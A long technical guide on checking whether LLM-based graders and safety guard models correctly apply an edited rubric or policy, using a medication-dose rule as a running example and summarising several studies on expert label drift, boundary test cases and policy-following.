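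The developer can measure the effect directly by adding a question to the labelling form that asks whether a competent colleague, reading the same rule, could reasonably give the other verdict. If the pharmacists say yes for 2% of answers under the old rule and 12% under the new one, the edit has made the rule more ambiguous, and the developer should fix the wording before judging the grader.

### Experts' standards move while they label

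A further complication is that people often work out what a criterion means by applying it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners who build products on language models used a tool called EvalGen. A model picked out well-known people, places and organizations from 100 tweets. The participants graded its output with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool proposed automatic checks that matched their grades.

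Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them initially required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, and failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how often the model fell slightly short, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant wondered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had only a hashtag, and said, "it's hard to know until you see it."

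One labeller twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The resulting labels reflect a standard the labeller no longer holds, although most labelling guides would recommend this kind of consistency.

The study is small, and each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. Participants were inventing their own criteria, which gave them more freedom than a pharmacist applying a finished rule. The researchers also did not measure how many grades would have changed on a second pass. *RubricCraft* (2026) nonetheless builds on the idea and calls EvalGen its closest precedent. It criticizes the usual practice of writing a rubric once, from the task alone, and treating it as correct. Instead, it tests the rubric against actual attempts and repairs it.

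Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Without telling the participants, they included one identical idea in both rounds. The two sets of ratings for that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect repetition. Ratings of originality were fairly stable (0.60), but ratings of clarity were much less so (0.28).

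The study's title overstates one part of the result. The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so the study is better evidence that raters were inconsistent than that their scores drifted the same way. Rating the promise of a research idea also leaves far more room for judgment than deciding whether a dose is on a packet.

Its second half is closer to the problem of an edited rubric. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model-based evaluator to the first round of ratings, so it learned people's opinions at one point in time, and then used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The new choices seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for how each participant's rating of the repeated idea had changed.

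The first responses an expert labels under a new rubric wording are the least reliable, because the expert is still working out what it means. It is better for each pharmacist to label about 20 practice answers and discuss the difficult ones before starting the labels that count. The instructions should say that pharmacists may change earlier verdicts and that matching last year's labels is not a goal. Giving the two pharmacists the answers in different random orders keeps a shift in their standards partway through from affecting the same answers for both.

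The findings also weaken the case for reusing old labels, even on answers that the edit doesn't touch. An old "pass" on an answer without a dose should still be right under the new medication rule, but it reflects the standard the pharmacist held that day, possibly in the first ten minutes of the first session. Borrowing the repeated idea from the Duke study, the developer can mix 40 old answers that the edit can't affect into the new batch, without marking them as old. If the pharmacists change their verdicts on 1 of the 40, the old labels are probably safe to keep. If they change 8, about a fifth of the verdicts are changing for reasons unrelated to the edit, and a comparison of old and new labels would wrongly attribute those changes to it.

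### Agreement where the rubric leaves the answer open

Even when expert labels are stable and unanimous, a grader's agreement with them doesn't show that it followed the rubric. It may agree because it shares the experts' habits. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where this is easy to see.

A user asks how to get to campus. Response A offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each response meets two that the other misses. If the two that A meets carry more weight, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if the two that B meets do, B wins by the same margin. The rubric gives no weights, so it doesn't determine a winner. A grader that picks one has added a premise, and if it doesn't state that premise, the researchers call the result silent value completion.

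To find out how often graders do this, they built a test of 4,200 pairs of responses in which the only difficulty was applying the rule. The prompt stated which response was better on each of five criteria, so the grader didn't have to read the responses. It also included the rule, which was to choose a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to declare the comparison undecided. The prompt explicitly banned counting which response had won more criteria.

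Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, applied the rule perfectly to the 2,855 pairs in which one response dominated or the two tied on every criterion. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner anyway 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then swapped the order of the responses and excluded choices that depended on position. All 577 remaining choices favored the response that won more criteria, although the prompt had banned choosing that way.

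In a similar test, letting models reason first nearly eliminated the problem, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgements. But although reasoning helps a grader follow a rule, it can't supply a missing one. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, real response text but no rule for trade-offs, it didn't state the premise that decided its judgement in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Even with an explicit rule, on conflicts drawn from a set of human ratings, it picked a winner in 16 of 45 presentations where it should have declined.

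Such verdicts can still match people's judgments. In another part of the study, which involved no language model, Pan and colleagues calculated winners directly from people's own scores on each criterion. They added a stated trade-off to settle comparisons that the strict rule had left undecided. The new winners disagreed with people's overall preferences only 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for comparisons the strict rule could settle. A grader that made a similar trade-off without reporting it would score very well against expert labels.

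A grader can agree with a particular expert without following the rubric, and it can also follow the rubric without agreeing with that expert. When the researchers applied the strict rule to a rater's own scores on each criterion, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of comparisons. When they used the average scores of other raters instead, disagreement rose to 28.8%, although the calculation was still correct.

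These experiments compare pairs of responses, whereas the rubrics described earlier judge one response at a time and state their weights. Stated weights specify how much each criterion counts, but a single criterion can still leave something unspecified. Pan and colleagues didn't test this. If the medication rule doesn't mention a country, and the grader and both pharmacists all assume American pharmacies, they will agree on the codeine answer every time. Their agreement wouldn't show whether the rule's wording supports that answer. The omission would become apparent only when a British pharmacist joined the team.

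Developers can guard against this by reusing the labelling question about a competent colleague. Where the experts say the rubric's text determines the verdict, agreement is evidence that the grader applied the text, though a grader with good medical habits could get many of these answers right without it. Where the text leaves the verdict open, agreement shows only that the grader and the experts make the same judgement calls.

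### Who counts as the expert?

The people who write a rubric are often not the people who label answers. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building an educational chatbot, describes a typical division of labour. The developers drafted the grading criteria to scale up assessment, but recognized they couldn't define good teaching themselves. Teaching experts reviewed the draft, made the criteria more descriptive and then looked at chatbot answers alongside the grader's ratings to judge whether the criteria captured anything meaningful. The developers later took over some of the evaluation to save time.

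Authors know what they meant, so they tend to read it into the sentence even when the wording leaves it out. Their labels will match the intended policy but will rarely expose a gap in the text. Specialists read the sentence without knowing what was intended, and they know facts the authors don't, such as which doses a packet lists. However, they may disagree with the policy. A pharmacist who believes that nobody should recommend ibuprofen without asking about kidney disease might fail the 200 mg answer, and the developer would record a grader error when the pharmacist actually disagrees with the rule.

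The pharmacist can give one verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion as written and another on whether it is good advice. The first tests the grader, and the second goes to the rubric's authors as a comment on the policy. The previous section suggested giving the pharmacists a short note on what the developer wants from the new rule. If they label the practice answers both before and after reading that note, any changed verdict points to something the authors intended but didn't write down. The grader would miss the same thing, because it is given only the written rule.

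It is less clear how specialized the experts need to be. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, which they warn could hide a real effect. For the medication rule, any pharmacist can read a packet, but answering the codeine question requires knowing the law in the countries where the assistant is available.

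Specialist knowledge can't settle some questions, such as whether the assistant should follow British or American rules, because that is a decision about the product. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a model decides what an unclear term means, it takes the decision away from people whom others can identify, question and overrule. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but their argument closely fits the rubric case. If neither the rubric's writers nor the pharmacists choose a country, the grader's default becomes the policy, and training spreads it to the assistant's answers.

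## Which cases should experts label after an edit?

If an edit changes the correct verdict from fail to pass for 5% of responses and leaves the rest unchanged, a grader that ignores the edit but makes no other mistakes will still agree with the experts 95% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa would also be high, at 0.90 if half of all responses deserve a pass under the new wording, so neither measure would make the failure obvious.

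A random sample of 200 responses would contain only about 10 that could reveal the fault. If the edit affected 1% of responses, the sample would contain about two, and about one in seven such samples would contain none.

Ordinary traffic may contain even fewer cases affected by the edit. A health assistant trained under the rule "The response gives no medication doses" has learned to avoid giving doses, so its current answers rarely include the doses printed on the packet, which the new rule allows. Such answers become common only after training on the new reward, when grading errors do the most harm.

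Some edits affect far more cases. For *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 public posts from the Chinese platform RedNotes and had 20 moderators rate how strongly each one stirred up hostility between men and women. Experts then wrote four exemptions to simulate a policy change, which changed the correct rating for 10,000 posts, or 20%. After the change, one fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77% to 65%. Lu and colleagues report results only for the test posts as a whole, so the drop could have come from posts with new ratings, posts with unchanged ratings, or both.

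### A validation set in three parts

To tell these faults apart, the developer needs two groups of responses chosen on purpose, as well as a random sample.

Changed-verdict cases show whether the grader applies the new wording. Unchanged-verdict cases near the boundary show whether it applies that wording too broadly, for example by passing the 800 mg answer along with the 200 mg one. The random sample can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Only the random sample can estimate how often the grader agrees with experts in everyday use, because the developer has filled the other two groups with rare and difficult cases.

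The table shows how closely three hypothetical graders agree with the experts after the medication edit. The assumed shares of ordinary answers are 5% for packet doses, 1% for prescription doses, and 4% for advice on sunscreen or skin cream. Half of the cases near the boundary whose verdicts the edit doesn't change deserve a fail.

| Fault after the edit | Changed-verdict cases | Unchanged-verdict cases near the boundary | Random sample |
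|---|---|---|---|
| Still fails every dose | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Passes every dose | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Fails advice on sunscreen and skin cream | 100% | 100% | 96% |

On the random sample alone, the grader that passes every dose looks best, although it has stopped enforcing the rule.

When an edit only loosens a rule, the developer needs to search for changed-verdict cases only among responses that failed the old criterion, and when it only tightens a rule, only among those that passed. A clarification has no changed-verdict cases, so the developer should fill that part of the label set with responses that the grader misjudged under the old text.

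### Labelling only the verdicts that moved

One way to save the experts' time is to run the grader on a large batch of responses with both the old and new rubrics, then ask the experts to label only the responses that get different grades.

Suppose a rubric edit changes the correct verdict on 100 responses in a batch of 2,000, but the grader changes its verdict on only 40. If the experts label only those 40 and find that 36 of the new verdicts are right, the edit looks 90% successful. But they never see the 64 other verdicts that the grader should have changed. If the grader ignored the edit completely, the experts would have nothing to label and would find no errors.

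The 40 responses whose verdicts changed are still worth labelling because they include any that the edit turned from right to wrong. The developer also needs expert labels on responses whose verdicts stayed the same, especially ones that mention a dose.

*RubricWorld* (2026) improves a grader by editing its rubric automatically, and it counts the verdicts that an edit corrects separately from those it breaks. It can count both because every answer already has a human score, whether or not the grader's verdict changed. If a rubric gives marks instead of a pass or fail, the method counts at each boundary between marks, so that getting better at telling a 2 from a 3 doesn't obscure getting worse at telling a 3 from a 4. It accepts the edit only after checking it on separate answers. The human scores stay fixed throughout, so the method suits edits that clarify the rubric but not edits that change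 the grading policy.

### A test with two conditions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid grader has to meet two conditions. It should keep its verdict when an edit to a response preserves the meaning that the criterion is about, and change its verdict when an edit changes that meaning. They measure each condition with its own number:

S = share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

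R = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Neither S nor R can be inferred from the other. A grader that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both average 0.5, and both are useless. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible by describing a grader that keeps or reverses its verdict at random, with any chosen probabilities. A developer who has shown that formatting and length don't change a grader's verdicts therefore knows nothing about its R.

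Researchers tested whether graders notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Each test began with a sentence that claimed only what the evidence supported. Some edits made the claim broader or firmer, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or by deleting a "may". Others changed only the formatting, formality or clause order. One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts and approximate length had stayed the same.

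Three people then compared the two versions of each sentence without knowing which was the original, and judged whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. A majority vote decided which edits to keep. The majority judged that 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning did so. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to preserve it were kept, mainly because the three disagreed too often about two kinds of edit that added words.

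Seven graders from seven developers scored the sentences. Chen and colleagues turned the scores into verdicts by choosing for each grader a cut-off at which S was at least 0.90, so that no grader could raise its R just by changing its verdicts more often. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning the graders kept their verdicts on nearly all the edits that didn't matter but failed to change them on about two thirds of the edits that did. R was 0.561 for the best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.093 for the worst, Llama 4 Scout.

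The true gap between R and S may be smaller. If the three people wrongly counted some harmless edits as changes of meaning, the measured R would be too low. The measured S could also be too high because two kinds of edit were discarded. None of the seven graders was its developer's most capable model. The paper reports four domains without naming them, and all its tests concern a single kind of judgement. Its abstract also reports an effect of asking models to be accurate, but the body lists that effect as unmeasured.

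### The same test for an edited criterion

Chen and colleagues edit the response and keep the criterion fixed. After a rubric edit, the developer has to keep the response fixed and compare the grader's verdicts under the old and new criterion. S becomes the share of cases with an unchanged expert verdict on which the grader's verdict also stays the same, and R becomes the share of cases with a changed expert verdict on which the grader's verdict also changes.

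The second version needs a stricter count that gives credit only when both verdicts are correct, so the developer needs an expert label for each wording. Otherwise, a grader that passed the 200 mg answer under the old medication rule and fails it under the new one would raise R, although both verdicts are wrong. Passing the 800 mg answer under both wordings would also raise S with two wrong verdicts.

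In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave graders a record of what an AI agent had done and a written safety policy, and asked them to judge whether the agent had behaved safely. They kept the record fixed and changed the policy. Some changes affected only the phrasing, so the verdict should have stayed the same. In another comparison, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, so some verdicts should have moved from unsafe to safe.

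Deciding whether a rewrite preserves a policy's meaning takes judgement. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and the default when the evidence is unclear. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that it preserved all six, and 97% passed at the first attempt. A developer could use the same checklist to check whether an edit meant to clarify a policy has changed its meaning.

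For the switch from strict to lenient, Weng and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed and in which direction, but did not check whether each one should have changed. A grader that called everything safe under the lenient policy would score perfectly on direction. Many of the study's records came from ASSEBench, a benchmark in which people labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differ for only about 10% of the records, so a grader that applies a lenient policy correctly should keep most verdicts the same.

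A grader can easily get a high S by ignoring the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reversing the criteria while keeping the responses fixed reversed the verdicts in less than a third of the pairs.

### Building cases near the boundary

The cleanest boundary cases are minimal pairs, two responses that differ in one detail that decides the verdict. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built such cases for ten language datasets by making small changes to existing test items that altered the correct answer, such as turning two dogs in an image caption into two cats. Models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the altered items. The paper also uses a score that gives credit only if a model gets every version of an item right. This score suits a rubric edit well, because a grader that passes both the 200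 mg and the 800 mg answers gets one right without applying the rule.

Gardner and colleagues recommend listing the distinctions that matter before writing any cases. They want a dataset's creators to write the cases, because they know which distinctions they meant to test, and advise against looking at a model's output while writing, which would tailor the cases to that model's weaknesses. A rubric's authors should likewise write the cases but leave the labels to the experts. For many of the datasets, 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work, so time is rarely an obstacle. Gardner's group cautions that such cases can show that a model gets a distinction wrong but can't confirm that it handles the distinction correctly everywhere.

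If a criterion has two conditions, experts should label a near miss for each, meaning a response that fails only that condition. In the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common error was accepting a response that met only one of two requirements. Experts should also label near misses in which something has been left out. The graders that Chen and colleagues tested detected a strengthened quantifier, such as "some" changed to "all", 44.5% of the time, but a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time.

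Minimal pairs can be artificial, so the developer also needs borderline cases from real traffic. Lu and colleagues describe a way to find them after a policy revision. Moderators search for keywords related to the revised rule, and software retrieves posts similar in meaning to a few examples. The moderators then read the results and relabel the posts that the revision affects. Both kinds of search miss cases that nobody imagined, which is another reason to keep the random sample. Weng and colleagues similarly oversampled records on which the strict and lenient labels differed. They wanted these to make up half of their 300 ASSEBench records, and a random draw would have supplied only about 30.

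The remaining source of cases is the experts, who can write responses that the assistant doesn't yet produce, such as ones with the packet doses it has learned to avoid. For edits that only change a number, a script can supply the new verdicts. *EDIT* (2026) changed mark schemes in ways that allowed the correct new score to be calculated exactly, for instance by rescaling the total points, and compared the change in the correct score with the change in the grader's score. A rubric author who raises a limit from three remedies to five could also calculate the new verdicts, once somebody has counted the remedies in each response.

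Near misses are hard for graders even when nobody has edited the rubric. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that paired medical reference answers with nearly identical altered versions. With the best rubrics, the grader scored the reference answer higher in fewer than 40% of pairs.

Boundary cases need expert labels regardless of who wrote them. Chen and colleagues found that their model, when it was supposed to pad a sentence without changing its meaning, often added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim firmer. In the first batch, people judged that 67% of 46 such sentences had changed in meaning. Three attempts at better instructions failed, but a script that searched for these phrases reduced the figure to 11%. Using a model to select the cases can be worse than using one to write them. An earlier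 version of their process rejected all 12 valid edits that made a claim firmer, and a set filtered that way would contain only the changes that a model already notices.

### Labels that a word count can predict

A validation set can also be too easy without its creators noticing. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, to predict which of two responses people or benchmark creators had marked as better. On the four public sets that allowed this comparison, the predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A grader's 67% agreement with those votes would therefore not be evidence that it judges quality.

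The leak persisted when the predictors saw one response at a time, as a grader with a pass-or-fail rubric does. On the same four sets, chance-corrected agreement was between 0.20 and 0.30 for single responses, compared with 0.10 to 0.35 for pairs. It was higher for single responses on two sets and lower on the other two. On a fifth set, made up of human ratings of single responses, it was only 0.07.

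Trying to remove one leak can create another. RewardBench, a test for reward models, was designed to keep models from winning by preferring longer answers, but the rule "choose the shorter answer" now matches the label on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three styles, had the smallest leak of the four when the predictors compared pairs, at 54.7%. In an extreme case, the surface predictors matched 99.6% of the labels in a set labeled directly by how each response had been generated.

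A hand-built set for a rubric edit could easily have this flaw. If a pharmacist writes all the failing answers in clipped sentences and the passing ones come from the chatbot, a grader can score well by recognizing the style. If every pass has "200 mg" and every fail has "800 mg", the size of the number is enough. The developer can prevent most of this in four ways:

- Take both passes and fails from every source, and vary length and tone within each group.
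- Don't tell the experts who wrote each answer or what verdict the writer intended.
- Test a few crude rules on the finished set, such as "pass the shorter answers" or "fail any number above 500", and replace cases if a rule does much better than chance.
- Never label an answer "fail" just because somebody asked a model for a bad one.

Chen and colleagues suggest comparing how well the best crude rule agrees with the labels and how well people agree with each other, both corrected for chance. The difference is how far a grader could outscore the rule on that set of cases by understanding the criterion.

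### A labelled set for the medication rule

The developer in the medication example needs 200 answers for the two pharmacists to label. These could be 70 answers whose verdict changed, 80 near the boundary whose verdict did not change, and 50 drawn at random from ordinary traffic. The invented answers below show what the set might contain, and the last one comes from the random sample.

| Answer recommends | Old rule | New rule | Why it is in the set |
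|---|---|---|---|
| One 200 mg ibuprofen tablet every four to six hours | Fail | Pass | The edit exists to allow this |
| Two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, as on the packet | Fail | Pass | Passes with a larger total dose than the 800 mg answer |
| 800 mg of ibuprofen three times a day | Fail | Fail | Over-the-counter product, but the dose isn't on the label |
| One 200 mg ibuprofen tablet every hour | Fail | Fail | The amount is on the label, but the interval isn't |
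| One 500 mg amoxicillin capsule three times a day | Fail | Fail | A normal dose of a prescription drug |
| An ordinary painkiller, following the packet | Pass | Pass | Names no dose |
| Half a litre of water and an hour's rest | Pass | Pass | Contains an amount, but no medicine |
| Sunscreen and a hat | Pass | Pass | Ordinary answer that the edit shouldn't affect |

Writing the cases can expose gaps in the rule. The hourly ibuprofen answer fails only if "dose" includes how often a person takes the tablet, which the rule leaves unclear. If the pharmacists split on it, the developer should settle the wording before using the answer to test the grader. The codeine answer belongs in a separate group until the developer names a country. Weng and colleagues similarly separate clear records from ambiguous ones, because a verdict that changes after a mere rephrasing is an error on a clear record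 but may be reasonable on an ambiguous one.

The pharmacists label every answer under the new rule and then, in a separate session, under the old one. Their labels determine which of the two deliberately chosen parts an answer belongs to. An answer that the developer wrote as a changed-verdict case moves to the unchanged-verdict cases if the pharmacists fail it under both rules.

Lu and colleagues checked a random 10% of their moderators' labels in each round and sent the batch back for relabelling unless agreement exceeded 95%. With only 200 answers, both pharmacists can label all of them. Sending work back until people agree is also risky near the boundary, where they may have real reasons to disagree.

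Related answers should stay together when the developer divides the set into tuning and test halves. If the 200 mg version of an answer is in the tuning half and the 800 mg version is in the test half, a rubric sentence written to fix the grading of the first will probably fix the second too, and the test results will look better than they should. The developer can avoid this by randomly assigning each family of related answers to one half.

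The test half then has 35 changed-verdict cases, 40 unchanged-verdict cases near the boundary and 25 ordinary answers. Earlier, the finished grader matched the pharmacists on 91 of the 100 test answers. Suppose those 91 are 33 changed-verdict cases, 33 unchanged-verdict cases near the boundary and all 25 ordinary answers. If 20 of the 40 unchanged-verdict cases deserved a fail, and the grader's seven errors on those 40 were all doses it should have failed, then it passed 7 of the 20. Training would reward the assistant for giving those doses, so the developer should fix the rule or the grader before training, even though the ordinary answers show no problem.

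## Do graders follow the new wording or keep applying the old one?

In several experiments, graders kept many of their old verdicts after researchers changed the rule, but that doesn't always mean they were still applying the old rule. If the grader in the medication example fails the 200 mg ibuprofen answer under the new wording, it may be applying the old sentence. It may also be treating any advice about doses as unsafe, copying an old example in its prompt, or too weak to apply either sentence reliably. These faults all produce the same verdict but need different fixes.

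The experiments closest to a rubric edit reverse a criterion, delete a rule from a policy, or judge the same content under two policies.

### Reversing the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether a grader's verdicts reverse when its criteria are reversed. The researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations and collected responses from two small open models, Gemma and Llama. Another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the grader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged every response under both versions. A response that meets a criterion should fail the reversed one, and vice versa, but the verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the Llama responses.

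The researchers conclude that the grader retains its original verdict. Their own breakdown points to another explanation:

| Verdicts under the two wordings | Gemma responses | Llama responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under one, fail under the other | 168 | 322 |
| Pass under both | 8 | 31 |
| Fail under both | 824 | 646 |

If the grader had kept applying the original criteria, responses that passed under the original wording would usually have passed under the reversed wording too. Only 8 Gemma responses passed under both. The grader passed 133 Gemma responses under one wording and 51 under the other, so about 7 would have passed both by chance if the verdicts were unrelated. Among the Llama responses, 31 passed both, and chance would give about 29. The two verdicts were therefore almost unrelated. The grader seems to fail most responses whatever the criterion asks.

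Some of the double fails may be correct. If a criterion requires the right starting dose and the reversed version requires a wrong one, a response that gives no dose fails both. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand but don't report how many were faulty. They also ran their models at a setting that makes output vary randomly, but didn't measure how often the grader gave the same verdict when given an identical prompt again.

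A second experiment in the paper kept the criterion the same and changed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The grader passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the opposite in 17.8%. Coin tosses would produce each result 25% of the time. Because the grader was this close to guessing, its results are weak evidence about whether graders keep applying old wording.

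The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdict from the criterion alone, without seeing the response. Its accuracy was between 80% and 88%, with passes and fails weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. Some criteria are hard for any response to meet, so the classifier could succeed even if the grader evaluated each response properly. But words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the grader marked as failed, so an edit that adds a negative may shift verdicts for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning.

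Graders respond to what a rubric contains. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that a rubric's content affected a grader's strictness more than the rubric's layout, the method of combining verdicts or the choice of grader model did. But a grader can pick up a rubric's general strictness and still miss an exception.

### Deleting the rule that the content broke

Guard models screen messages against written safety rules and return "safe" or "unsafe", which is close to a grader's job. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested three of these models on content that broke at least one rule in a list. They deleted only the rules the content broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict.

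After a rule was deleted, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized model that takes its rules from the prompt, did so only 36% of the time. Yet DynaGuard was the most accurate of four models, at 81.7%, in a separate comparison with the full list of rules in place. A developer who tested the models only under a fixed policy would have chosen the one that changed its verdict least often when a rule was deleted.

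Li and colleagues also deleted the entire list of rules, and all three models then called nearly everything safe. If DynaGuard had simply learned that certain content is always unsafe, it should have kept flagging that content. It did so only when the prompt contained some rules, even ones that didn't seem to cover the content. It may have stretched a similar rule to fit, or a list of prohibitions may bias it towards finding a violation. In some cases, a remaining rule may have forbidden the content, which would make "unsafe" the correct label.

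The researchers conclude that specialized training eroded DynaGuard's ability to follow rules. This is an inference, because they compared DynaGuard with a general model half its size, not with the model it was trained from.

### The same content under different policies

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, also changes the rules while the content stays the same. It presents a guard model for text and images and a benchmark with 2,000 examples of changed rules. The examples form four groups of 500, depending on whether the content is unsafe under a standard list of harms and whether the rules in the prompt forbid it. Only the rules in the prompt determine the correct verdict. The table shows how often two general models gave the correct verdict.

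| Content under the standard list | Forbidden by the rules in the prompt? | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Unsafe | No | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| Unsafe | Yes | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Safe | Yes | 38.0% | 51.8% |

The rules in the prompt allow the content in the first two rows, so a model that followed only the prompt should do equally well in both. Both models were about 20 percentage points worse when the content was normally unsafe. In the last two rows, where the rules forbid the content, both were 13 or 14 points worse when it was normally safe. The groups contain different content, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap, but in both comparisons the models did worse when the prompt's rules disagreed with the standard list.

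The medication edit resembles the second row because it allows something the assistant's rules used to forbid. Both models still flagged about one in four such examples. Judging by the last row, edits that add a prohibition look even harder for graders to follow.

### Do newer and larger graders have the same problem?

The reversed-criterion and deleted-rule results come from open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested commercial models released in 2026, but on images. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, contains 265 images and 28 policies, with each policy written for a setting such as medical education or a family-safe service. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in an educational picture that a family-safe policy would block. All but three of the images should pass in some prompts and be blocked in others.

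Three models first described each image's contents, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. A program then applied each policy's rules to the description, so an image's label changes only when the policy does. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, and the model has to block the image if any of them forbids it.

The researchers pair prompts that show the same image but need opposite verdicts for the same category. A model gets credit only if it is right on both prompts. This is the strict count recommended in the previous section for changed-verdict cases.

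| Model | Accuracy on single prompts | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

The researchers trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B for this task. Among the other models, the larger Qwen model did much better than the smaller one, but even the best commercial model gave at least one wrong verdict in about half of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had an F1 score of only 39.8% for unsafe images, which suggests that it often allowed an image under both policies.

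Part of the difficulty is recognizing what the image shows. People who judged samples from the benchmark were right about 89% of the time. If their errors fell at random, they would get both verdicts right in about 79% of pairs, so 79% is a fairer target than 100%. A grader that reads text doesn't have to recognize a weapon in a blurry photograph, so it might come closer to that target.

The percentages from small models therefore shouldn't be applied to a strong text grader. Qwen2.5-7B could barely apply a criterion at all, and a model that can will make different mistakes. Larger models also show the tendency, though. In the tests by Pan and colleagues described earlier, GPT-6.1-sol sometimes picked a winner when an explicit rule required it to decline. Getting a usable number for a particular grader and edit requires testing that grader on that edit.

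### Why an old verdict survives

One reason a grader may not follow new wording is that it applies concepts learned in training instead of the written definition. Political scientists have met this problem when using models to sort news reports into categories of events defined in a codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) points out that a label such as "protest" can have different written definitions in different studies. If the model applies the concept of protest it learned in training, variables that researchers defined differently can end up measuring the same thing.

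*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tests whether a model applies a codebook's definitions or relies on its category names. Its codebook has 15 categories of political events, including "agree", "threaten" and "assault". The test swaps names between categories but leaves the definitions unchanged. A model that relies on the names will keep its old labels after the swap. Other versions of the test replace the names with neutral labels or remove the definitions.

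A developer could run the same test on a rubric by replacing "over-the-counter product" with an invented term, such as "group K product", and defining group K as products that shops sell without a prescription. If the verdicts improve, the grader was probably applying a different definition of "over-the-counter" from the rubric's.

The direct evidence for this cause comes from *SingGuard*'s four groups, where verdicts leaned towards the standard list of harms even though the rules in the prompt had changed. The groups contained different content, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

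Fine-tuning on one policy is a second cause, and Lu and colleagues provide the best test of it. They compared Qwen3.5-35B with and without fine-tuning. After the four exemptions to their moderation policy took effect, the fine-tuned version's average precision fell by 12 percentage points. The version without fine-tuning, which had the policy in its prompt, lost only 4 points, from about 50% to 46%, though it also had less room to fall because it started lower. Fine-tuning was still worthwhile, since the fine-tuned version remained far more accurate after the change, at 65%.

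Old examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In another of their tests, Qwen3.5-35B received similar past posts with the ratings moderators gave them under the original policy. Average precision fell from 65% to 54% after the policy changed. Outdated examples still worked better than no examples, which gave 46%. It isn't clear whether the prompt with examples also contained the new policy, so the drop may partly reflect missing instructions.

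Other text in the rubric may also still imply the old rule. In the name-swapping probe, the codebook's definition of "request" includes a sentence saying that demands made as demonstrations count as "protest", and the swap leaves that sentence unchanged. A model that followed it would appear to ignore the new mapping even though it was following the rubric's text. Similarly, a health rubric could contain a criterion such as "The response refers questions about doses to a pharmacist", which fits the old medication rule better than the new one.

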